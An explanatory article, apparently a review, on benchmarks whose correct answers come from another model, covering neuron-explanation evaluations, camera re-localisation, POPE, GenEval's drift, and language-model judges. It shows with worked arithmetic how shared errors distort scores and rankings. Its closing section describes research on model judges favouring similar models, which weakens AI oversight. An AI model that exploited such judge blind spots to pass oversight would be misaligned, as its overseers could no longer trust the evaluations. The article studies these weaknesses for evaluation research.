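# Benchmarks whose correct answers come from another model: what their scores show, and how well they represent real neural networks

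## How a model comes to supply the correct answers

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of items, such as photographs or exam questions, the answers that count as correct (its *reference answers*), and a rule for scoring a system's answers. People used to supply nearly all reference answers, for example by looking at a photograph and recording that it showed a dog. Many newer benchmarks take them from another model, called the *reference model*. This may be an object detector, which finds and names things in pictures; a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to an object or material; or a language model of the kind behind chatbots.

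A system that scores 90% agrees nine times in ten with the source of the labels, whether that source is people or a detector. When the labels come from a detector, a photograph that both the system and the detector get wrong in the same way raises the score as much as one that both get right. Such mistakes are *shared errors*, and the score alone doesn't show how many there are. The problem is worst in interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, because people there often have no answers of their own to compare with.

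### Why models replaced human annotators

The most obvious reason to let a model supply the correct answers is that human labels are expensive. To check thoroughly whether the description "lizards" fits one unit inside an image classifier, researchers need a human verdict on every picture in the test collection. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would cost about $600 for one unit and one description, with three paid raters per picture, and $108,000 for its full comparison of methods. The researchers cut the total to $720, mainly by showing raters only the most informative pictures, which they found using SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image. So even this human study uses a model, but the use is fairly harmless because the researchers weight each answer to undo the effect of the selection.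 In one variant, SigLIP's estimate also serves as a starting guess that the raters' votes then revise, so it does affect the labels.

Paid raters make mistakes too. In a trial with clear-cut concepts such as lizards, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters contradicted the dataset's own labels about 13% of the time. This error rate is a bigger problem when the concept is rare. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show a lizard, a single rater who errs at random on 13% of the photographs will mark about 44 of those with a lizard and about 6,500 without one.

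The number of neurons is another reason to use a model instead of people. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model that is tiny by present standards. Having people check the same neurons would cost about $184 million at $600 per neuron, though that price comes from image networks and is only a rough guide.

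Researchers can pay people to label photographs, since anyone can see whether a photo contains a dog. They can't get the correct answers this way when the question is what a particular neuron in GPT-2 does, because nobody knows.

### Neurons, features and a dashboard with too few lamps

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single number, its *activation*. A high activation means the neuron responds strongly to the current input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text mentions a dog or is in French. To explain a network, researchers pick a *component* of it, which may be a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words in a language model) or a pattern of activation across many neurons.

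Trained networks often depart from the tidiest arrangement, in which each feature has its own neuron. The essay *Zoom In* describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*.

A car dashboard with three warning lamps for six possible faults illustrates the idea. Low oil lights the first lamp, a flat battery the second and worn brakes the third, while each of the other three faults lights a different pair. Each lamp lights for three different faults, so no lamp has a single meaning. A driver with the manual can still identify the fault from the pattern if only one fault occurs at a time. If the oil is low and the battery is also flat, the first two lamps light together, and the driver mistakes this for the fault that lights that pair.

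In *superposition*, a layer of a network stores more features than it has dimensions (roughly, than it has neurons), so the features overlap and interfere. This works because most features are absent from most inputs. Superposition is a common explanation of polysemantic neurons, though not the only one. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature.

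Without the manual, a patient driver with a long log of lamp readings could work out which patterns recur, and so recover the list of faults, though not their names. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does roughly this for a network. Researchers record a layer's activations on many inputs, then train a second network to rebuild each record from a few patterns in a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models because polysemantic neurons made poor units of explanation. The method doesn't name the patterns, so the paper gets names from a language model, using OpenAI's automated procedure.

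### Why a real neuron has no answer key

Training automatically adjusts the strengths of a network's connections until its outputs improve, and nobody assigns a neuron its function. Researchers can then compute a neuron's activation on any input exactly, but they have no description that summarizes those activations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers therefore have to estimate a network's features, and they usually test the estimates indirectly, for example by how well a description predicts when a feature is active.

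There may be no usable sentence that correctly describes a neuron. OpenAI concedes that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short description, or may track a concept that people have no word for. The phrase "what the neuron does" is also ambiguous. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the description "activates on full stops" doesn't distinguish between the two.

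People can usually come up with an explanation for a neuron, whether or not it is correct. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns of explanations that are products of human storytelling, and reports that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

### Network Dissection: from human labels to a segmentation model

One method went from human answers to model answers within three years. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to name the units of image classifiers automatically. They first assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They ran the images through a classifier and kept, for each unit, the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. Then they compared those regions with the marked regions for each of 1,197 concepts.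 Their measure was intersection over union (IoU), taken over the whole collection:

IoU = pixels in both the unit's region and the concept's region ÷ pixels in at least one of them

If a unit is active on 100 pixels, people marked 100 pixels as "dog", and 50 pixels are in both sets, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Each unit is named after the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but using other thresholds didn't change the ranking of networks.

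The method can only match units to concepts on its list, so a unit that responds cleanly to something absent from Broden gets a poor score. Even then, some labels came from a program, which generated the colour names based on earlier work on how people name colours. Bau and colleagues asked paid raters to judge names for the units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

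Broden could not be used for image generators, because the pictures they produce are new and have no labels. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore used a segmentation model to label the generated pictures. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used the same approach for classifiers, on ordinary photographs. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) attribute the change to labelled images being expensive and slow to collect. They add that a segmentation model is itself trained on densely labelled images, so the approach still depends indirectly on human annotators.

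Xiao, Liu and colleagues trained the segmenter to recognise as many kinds of visual concept as possible (*Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, 2018). Bau and colleagues give its mean IoU as 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. These are averages over many classes, some of them presumably rare, and the segmenter may well do better on trees and skies. Even so, its errors make any unit's score harder to interpret. Unit 150 of one scene classifier overlapped with the segmenter's airplanes at an IoU of only 9.0%, which could mean that the unit detects airplanes poorly or that the segmenter does. Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection with its own labels. A simple threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This result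 does not depend on the segmenter, so it is better evidence of how well the unit detects airplanes.

Bau and colleagues also compared the segmenter's labels with people's for units in an image generator. People agreed on a word for 201 of 512 units. The segmenter gave a confident label to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. The five rejections may not be the segmenter's mistakes, because people judged each unit from 20 pictures and the algorithm used 1,000. For one unit, the highlighted regions were mostly sofas in the 20 pictures that activated it most strongly, but mostly ceilings in the larger sample. The other 47 units got no confident label, partly because the segmenter lacked concepts for them. One, for example, responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture. The segmenter did worse on a weaker generator, whose distorted bedrooms led it to output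 the labels "sky" and "building".

### Four jobs in one evaluation

The error with those bedrooms arose because the network under study made the test pictures and a model with no experience of such pictures labelled them. Every evaluation of this kind involves four jobs. Something must define the target, which is what an answer has to match, and something must make the test inputs. An *explainer*, which may be a method, a model or a person, writes the description, and a *judge* decides whether it is right.

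Researchers have divided these jobs very differently. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) used language models for nearly all of them, including acting as the neuron. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) had people describe the features of six image models and used CLIP, a model that measures how well texts and images match, to score the descriptions.

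| Evaluation | Target | Test inputs | Explainer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | Units of trained classifiers | Existing images | Best match among human labels | The same overlap score |
| Bau and colleagues, 2018 | Units of a trained image generator | Pictures from that generator | Best match among a segmenter's labels | The same overlap score |
| OpenAI | Neurons of GPT-2 | Text | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
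| Schwettmann and colleagues, synthetic neurons | A language model under instructions | Words that the explainer picks | A language model | A language model |
| Colin and colleagues, descriptions | SAE features of six image models | Mostly photographs | People | CLIP |

A benchmark becomes circular when one model does several of these jobs, or when different models with the same biases do them. If a language model uses the word "sports" in an unusual way, it may write "sports" as an explanation and then, as judge, apply the same unusual meaning when it checks the explanation. A second language model trained on much the same text may be no better as a judge.

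How much harm this does depends on which jobs the same model does. GPT-4 both explained GPT-2's neurons and judged the explanations, but it had no control over how those neurons activated. To judge an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation scored well only if the predictions matched the real ones. Most explanations scored low, and only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored 0.8 or more. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, since GPT-4 may have misapplied a good explanation. When a language model also generates the neuron's activations, the explanations are no longer checked against a real network.

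Colin and colleagues used CLIP to score the descriptions and also included it among the six models they compared. CLIP's features scored 0.266 for how well the descriptions fitted them, below two conventionally trained classifiers (0.273 and 0.274) and slightly above the three other large general-purpose models. Its small lead over those three could reflect a small bias in its favour or features that really are a little clearer. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other text-and-image models and got similar results, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.94, which makes a large bias unlikely.

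### Estimating a fact and constituting one

A detector that labels whether a photograph contains a dog estimates a fact that does not depend on the detector. The label can therefore be wrong, and a person can count the detector's mistakes by checking a sample of the photographs. Reference answers of this sort are *pseudo ground truth*, meaning estimates that researchers treat as observations.

Now suppose that researchers build an artificial neuron out of the same detector. Their program runs the detector on any picture and returns its confidence that a dog is present. This program is a *synthetic neuron*, and its function is *planted ground truth* because the researchers built it in. The detector's output is now the neuron's activation rather than an estimate of it, so it is correct by definition.

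Suppose the detector also responds to wolves. This is an error in the photograph benchmark's answer key, but it is part of the synthetic neuron's function. An explainer that reports "dogs and wolves" therefore describes the neuron better than its makers' label, "dogs". A judge that compares explanations with that label would give the more accurate explanation a lower score. So although a synthetic neuron's behaviour is certain, somebody still has to check that the label in the answer key describes it correctly.

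Real neurons have neither kind of answer, because nobody designed their functions and people can't recognize a neuron's meaning by looking at it, as they would recognize a dog. So is a system that scores well against a detector's labels right about dogs, or does it only agree with the detector? And what reason does an explainer's high score on neurons that people built give us to believe its descriptions of neurons that nobody designed?

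## What agreement with a reference model measures, with evidence from computer vision

We can use simple arithmetic to calculate limits on how often a system is wrong from its score against a detector's labels and the detector's own error rate.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. The method under test is wrong on a share e_M of the questions, the reference model is wrong on a share e_R, and both are wrong on a share b, the rate of shared errors.

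With only two possible answers, the method and the reference agree if both are right and also if both are wrong. At least one of them is wrong on a share e_M + e_R − b of the questions (the sum of the two rates counts the shared errors twice, so b comes off once). Both are therefore right on 1 − e_M − e_R + b. Adding the share b on which both are wrong gives the score:

agreement = 1 − e_M − e_R + 2b

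*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) derives this formula for any two yes/no classifiers. It doesn't apply to a synthetic neuron built from a detector (for instance, Grounding DINO combined with the segmentation model SAM), because the neuron's output is correct by definition.

Each error that the method shares with the reference means two fewer disagreements than if they had made separate errors. They disagree on two questions if each gets a different one wrong, but on none if they give the same wrong answer to the same question.

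Suppose the reference is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. Method A is wrong on 80, and its errors are independent of the reference's, so both are wrong on 8. Method B is wrong on 120, and the reference is also wrong on 80 of those.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Method and reference both right | 828 | 860 |
| Only the method wrong | 72 | 40 |
| Only the reference wrong | 92 | 20 |
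| Both wrong | 8 | 80 |
| Score (both right or both wrong) | 83.6% | 94.0% |
| True error rate | 8% | 12% |

B scores more than ten points higher, although it makes 50% more mistakes. A method that was never wrong would score 90%, which is still below B, and one that copied the reference would score 100%.

Usually nobody knows b, but it can't be negative and it can't exceed either error rate. Write d for the disagreement, which is 1 minus the score, so d = e_M + e_R − 2b. With no shared errors, d is the sum of the two error rates. With as many shared errors as possible, d is the difference between them. The method's true error rate must therefore satisfy

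|d − e_R| ≤ e_M ≤ d + e_R

B disagrees with the reference on 6% of questions, so its true error rate is between 4% and 16%. For A, the range is 6.4% to 26.4%. The ranges overlap, so knowing both scores and the reference's error rate isn't enough to tell which method is better. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the uncertainty doesn't come from sampling.

A score above 1 − e_R is a warning sign. It means that d is smaller than e_R, which is only possible if the method shares more than half of its errors with the reference. B's 94% is above the 90% that a perfect method would get, and B shares two thirds of its errors with the reference. This check requires an estimate of e_R, which people can get by checking a sample of the reference's answers. They can also use that sample to correct the score statistically.

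### When the better method still wins

If every method's errors are independent of the reference's, then b = e_M × e_R and the formula becomes

agreement = 1 − e_R − e_M(1 − 2e_R)

As long as the reference is right more than half the time, a method with fewer errors gets a higher score, but the gaps between methods shrink. If the reference is wrong 10% of the time, a true difference of 4 points shows up as 3.2.

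The ranking is also safe if the reference's error rate is much smaller than the gaps between methods. Since b lies between 0 and e_R for every method, shared errors can favour one method over another by at most 2e_R, so any larger lead is real. This threshold is 2 points for a reference with a 1% error rate and 20 points for one with a 10% error rate. Many smaller leads will be real too, but the scores alone don't show which.

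Independence between models' errors is hard to establish without human labels. Platanios and colleagues show that the error rates of three classifiers can be calculated from their agreement rates alone if their errors are independent and each is right more than half the time, because three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. If the errors may be dependent, there are more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many combinations of error rates fit the same data.

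This can go badly wrong in the example above if A's errors are also independent of B's, so that A and B agree on 81.9% of questions. Solving the three equations as if all errors were independent gives error rates of 1.9% for the reference, 4.3% for B and 15.1% for A, while the true rates are 10%, 12% and 8%. For dependent errors, Platanios and colleagues suggest choosing the solution with the least dependence, and their estimates on two real data sets came within a few percentage points of the truth. In the example, their rule would pick the same wrong answer, because fully independent errors fit the agreement rates perfectly.

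### Camera positions with two reference algorithms

Camera re-localisation means working out from a picture where in a known place the camera was and which way it pointed, which robots and augmented-reality devices need to know. People are bad at judging this directly, so most benchmarks use an algorithm's estimates as pseudo ground truth. *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation* (Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of changing that algorithm and found that the ranking of re-localisation methods depended on which one supplied the reference.

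They compared two kinds of algorithm. *Structure-from-motion* uses ordinary colour pictures. It finds distinctive points, matches them across many pictures, and solves for the positions of the points and cameras together, minimising the distance in pixels between where each point should appear in a picture and where it does. *Depth-based SLAM* (simultaneous localisation and mapping) uses a camera that also measures the distance to surfaces. It builds a 3D model as the camera moves and fits each new set of depth measurements to the model, minimising distances in space.

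The 7Scenes benchmark, a set of seven small indoor scenes, originally took its reference camera positions from KinectFusion, a depth-based system. KinectFusion never goes back to correct all the positions together, so small errors build up as the camera moves. Brachmann and colleagues made a second set of reference positions for the same pictures with COLMAP, a structure-from-motion program.

Neither set was clearly better. The structure-from-motion positions had lower pixel errors (1.25 pixels in the scene "Chess", compared with 1.74 for the original positions), while the original positions mostly aligned the depth measurements more closely. Each set did better on the quantity that its own algorithm minimises. The structure-from-motion positions gave a more consistent overall layout, and the original ones gave sharper objects in the foreground.

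The two sets differ by centimetres, which matters because 7Scenes counts a picture as correctly located if the estimate is within 5 cm and 5 degrees of the reference. The bounds for yes/no questions also apply to distances. If a reference position is 3 cm from the truth and a method's estimate is 4 cm from the reference, the estimate is between 1 and 7 cm from the truth.

Active Search, a classical method almost ten years old at the time, located 68.7% of pictures correctly when scored against the original reference, and came last. When scored against the structure-from-motion reference, it located 98.5% correctly and came first. Its score in the scene "Pumpkin" rose from 34.1% to 99.6%. The previous leader, a version of the neural method DSAC* that uses depth measurements, went from 94.7% to 95.3% but dropped to the bottom part of the ranking because the others overtook it.

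Active Search tends to reproduce the imperfections of structure-from-motion because it matches the same type of image feature and also minimises pixel errors. But the methods also build their maps, or train their networks, from reference positions for a separate set of pictures, so better maps could explain part of the improvement.

Another experiment by Brachmann and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They kept the original positions for the map-building pictures and adjusted only the test positions to reduce pixel errors. Active Search's score rose from 68.7% to 79.5%, while the score for DSAC* with depth fell from 94.7% to 93.2%. About 11 of Active Search's 30 extra points therefore came from changing the correct answers alone.

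The structure-from-motion positions may be closer to the truth, in which case Active Search rightly ranked first. The experiments can't settle this because nobody knows the true positions. But they do undermine the common beliefs in the field that methods with depth measurements beat those without and that learned methods of DSAC*'s type beat classical ones indoors. Both beliefs were based on benchmarks with depth-based references.

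Brachmann and colleagues see no full solution. They suggest publishing several sets of reference positions, comparing only methods that resemble the reference to a similar degree, or testing methods in an actual application. They also suggest using a tolerance large enough to make the differences between references irrelevant, but this can also hide differences between methods. On a second benchmark, 12Scenes, nearly every method does well at 5 cm, and the methods' scores differ only at tolerances around 1 cm, where the choice of reference matters again.

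### Object questions and the labels behind them

The POPE benchmark tests whether models that answer questions about pictures report objects that aren't there. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version has 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has three questions about objects marked in it and three about objects not marked in it. The absent objects are either chosen at random, common in the whole collection ("popular"), or often found with the objects in the picture ("adversarial").

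The list of objects can also come from a segmentation model, so researchers can build the test from unlabelled photographs. Li and colleagues tried this with SEEM. If the segmenter misses a chair, "chair" may be listed as absent, and a model that correctly answers "yes" loses a point. This error is most likely to affect the adversarial questions, because they ask about objects that are likely to be in the photograph.

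The three models tested ranked in the same order with human lists and with the segmenter's, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the segmenter's lists are reliable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the three, LLaVA, answered "yes" about 99% of the time and so gets roughly half of any balanced set of questions right whatever the labels are. On the adversarial questions, InstructBLIP's lead over MiniGPT-4 also shrank from 7.8 points with human lists (74.4% correct against 66.6%) to 0.6 points with the segmenter's (62.5% against 61.9%).

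On F1, the paper's main measure, InstructBLIP kept a clear lead. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it confirms. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the segmenter's finer distinctions between objects. The two versions also ask different questions, so label errors can't explain the whole difference.

Human-made lists also have errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel POPE's 500 photographs and reach a consensus. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one case, the original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

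Many of the models had made the same mistakes as the annotators, so these errors had counted as correct under the original labels. After the correction, the number of false "yes" answers to the random questions almost doubled for most models. InternVL2.5-26B's count, for example, rose from 60 to 111.

The corrections also changed the ranking of the 17 models by average F1. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%, so the excess of "yes" labels favoured the smaller one. About 5.5% of all the labels were wrong, so by the 2e_R rule only an accuracy lead above 11 points would have been reliable. The accuracy of all 17 models lay between 87.1% and 90.5%.

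Researchers still use POPE, some with the corrected labels. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a faster way for models to answer questions about pictures. By the original labels, 234 of the answers this method gave after a single look were wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were to questions that Neuhaus and Hein had removed as ambiguous, and 56 were real mistakes. The corrected labels also increased SpecLook's lead over its closest rival on the adversarial questions from 1.3 points to 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the model used. The label errors had hidden part of a real difference, as the formula predicts for errors that are roughly independent.

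### How a detector grades image generators

In POPE and 7Scenes, every method gets the same pictures, so the reference's error rate is the same for all of them. When the systems under test generate the pictures, the error rate can differ between systems, because a detector may be more accurate on one generator's style than on another's.

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, introduced what became one of the most popular benchmarks of this kind. It has 553 short prompts such as "a photo of a blue cow". A generator makes four pictures for each, and a program checks them in steps:

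1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO's photographs, finds the objects and their outlines. It must find every object in the prompt.
2. If the prompt specifies a number, the program counts the detected objects. It counts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, because at the usual threshold of 0.3 the detector finds too many.
3. If the prompt specifies a position, the program compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects.
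4. If the prompt specifies a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and has CLIP, the model that matches texts with images, choose among a list of colours.

GenEval passes a picture only if everything in the prompt is right. Ghosh and colleagues compared its results with 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 pictures. GenEval agreed with people on 83% of pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. On the pictures where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. Its known failures included clip art, overlapping objects of the same kind, and objects with holes, which cause errors in the colour check.

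For a benchmark like this, the errors enter the score differently:

reported score = share of correct pictures − share wrongly rejected + share wrongly accepted

The two kinds of error can cancel out, so a reported score can be close to the true one even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

### GenEval's drift from human judgement

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked whether GenEval still matched people's judgement after two years of progress in image generation. They collected 23,226 human annotations of pictures from eight generators. Three people judged whether each picture fitted its prompt, and their majority verdict was used. The first three columns of numbers in the table below come from the paper and are for generators that received the prompts unchanged. The last column is a calculation explained below the table.

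| Generator | GenEval score (%) | People's score (%) | GenEval minus people | Same difference for a judge with fixed 17% error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 | +2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 | −8.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 | −9.2 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.1 | −7.9 |
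| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 | −12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 | −14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 | −14.7 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. People ranked Gemini first, but it came third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Many generators can use a language model to expand the prompt before drawing. With expanded prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four newest generators, which left little room for improvement. GenEval's scores for the same pictures were between 79.6% and 87.2%, which made that room look much larger.

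Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift* and attribute it to the changing look of generated pictures, which a detector trained on older photographs judges less and less accurately. But part of the widening gap has a simpler explanation. As generators improve, there are more correct pictures for the judge to wrongly reject and fewer incorrect ones for it to wrongly accept. Suppose a judge always rejects 17% of correct pictures and accepts 17% of incorrect ones, roughly in line with the 83% agreement from 2023. For a generator that is right 42.5% of the time, the judge wrongly rejects 7.2% of all pictures and wrongly accepts 9.8%, so the score is 2.6 points too high. For one that is right 93.1% of the time, it wrongly rejects 15.8% and wrongly accepts 1.2%, so the score is 14.7 points too low.

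The equal rates are an assumption, but the last column of the table shows that a judge that never got worse could produce most of the observed trend. Such a judge can't explain why GenEval underrates Gemini by 6.7 points more than Qwen-Image when people score the two almost equally. The detector or the colour check must be less accurate on Gemini's pictures.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of drift. VQAScore is a newer scoring method that asks a question-answering model whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Kamath and colleagues ran it with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. They measured how often a correct picture gets a higher score than an incorrect one, which doesn't depend on how many of the pictures are correct. Each version did well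 on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. This pattern followed each version's own release date, which favours drift as the explanation, though newer generators may also make subtler mistakes.

The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has harder prompts and a scoring method called Soft-TIFA, which splits each prompt into parts ("three pink pigs" has three), asks a model about each part and averages the probabilities. Soft-TIFA scores a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, and it declined less than VQAScore on newer generators. It also ranks the generators in almost the same order as people do. But its scores for whole prompts are 2.7 to 13.6 points too high across all eight generators, so they don't reliably show what share of pictures are right. The largest gap was for Gemini, which scored 44.6 with Soft-TIFA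 and 31.0 with human raters.

Later papers report that the original GenEval errs in both directions. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them, or 83.7%. However, the auditor is itself a model, and an audit of rejected pictures can only find that the score was too low. *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted pictures that people rate poorly. The two findings are compatible because GenEval only checks whether a picture matches the prompt, which a distorted picture can still do. Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators about quality in a separate question to keep it out of the comparison.

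A very high GenEval score is now hard to interpret. *RAISE* (2026) reports 94% for a method that checks its own pictures with tools and refines them. Pictures that people accepted about 95% of the time scored only 80% to 87% on GenEval, so the method's pictures must suit GenEval's detector unusually well. They may be clearer, with objects that don't overlap. But if the method's tools make the same mistakes as the detector, the method will also tend to keep pictures that the detector accepts but people would reject.

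### Where automatic references are good enough

Researchers have good reason to keep using these benchmarks. GenEval requires more than 2,000 pictures per generator, and a team training a generator wants to test it repeatedly. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which still runs GenEval with its original detector, scores its models automatically throughout training. Having three human annotators judge every picture that often would be impractical.

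A fixed detector, unlike groups of people, also gives the same verdict on the same picture every time. People's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 57% in the 2023 study by Ghosh and colleagues and 42.5% in the 2025 study, but the pictures and questions differed. The first study asked about objects, counts, colours and positions one by one, while the second asked for a single verdict. Judged by the first study's human scores, GenEval was already 7 points too low for this generator in 2023, and 11 points too low for the best one. The near-perfect match at the start of the drift therefore depends partly on which human judgements one uses. A detector's verdicts are at least comparable from year to year, as long as nobody updates it. Kamath and colleagues advise against using GPT-4o as a judge because its owner can change or withdraw it.

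Large differences between generators remain despite all of these errors. Qwen-Image scores 37 points higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1 on GenEval and 50 points higher when people do the scoring, and no plausible pattern of shared errors would reverse that order. But papers on image generation typically report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, which is less than the 6.7-point difference in the benchmark's error between two generators that people consider almost equally good.

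## Language models as judges: shared errors and correction with human labels

Good answers to open-ended questions, such as requests for an essay or advice, vary too much to be graded against a fixed answer key, so researchers increasingly have a large language model (LLM) grade them. This practice is known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

### How a language model grades answers

The use of language models as judges spread with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which describes three ways of grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct answer for comparison.

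Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as models are added, since 20 models form 190 pairs and 100 models form 4,950. Single-answer grading can miss small differences, and its scores may change if researchers switch judges. A reference answer helps a judge that can't answer the question itself, but someone has to write it, and many open-ended questions have no single correct answer.

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people on a sample of answers. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, a rate that *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes as comparable to the agreement between two people. The same paper cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 10 but could reliably distinguish only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

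Sometimes the labels used to validate a judge also come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, had human expert scores for 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is between one model and another, as the paper points out.

High agreement with people also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, as with detectors, a lead is only certain to be real if it is more than twice the judge's error rate. For a judge with 85% agreement, that means a lead of more than 30 points.

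Using a judge's answers as the key can even reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, while Model B gets them right and 15 more. A matches the judge on the 80 questions and on the 15 that both get wrong, so it scores 95. B is more accurate but scores only 85, because each extra correct answer differs from the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses whenever the questions have two possible answers and every model under test gets right everything that the judge does. They also ranked the ten best models on the general-knowledge test MMLU using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on that test. The resulting order was very different from the correct one, though not fully reversed.

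### Language models make the same mistakes

The harm from a judge's errors depends on whether the models under test make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 and 71 models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

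On the smaller leaderboard, two models that picked wrong options at random would pick the same one a third of the time, but the real models did so 60% of the time. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, the real models picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these factors.

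Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. Even two models with nothing in common would often choose the same one. The leaderboards' answer keys may also contain mistakes, in which case two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. This would affect the best models most, because they make few real mistakes.

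Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions that it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favour similar models when they grade free-text answers. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so if their errors were independent:

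CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are 80% and 70% accurate on questions with four options, then by chance both are right on 56% of questions and both pick the same wrong option on another 2%, which makes chance agreement 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. A CAPA of zero would mean the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than only its top choice.

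The experiment used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU covering 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

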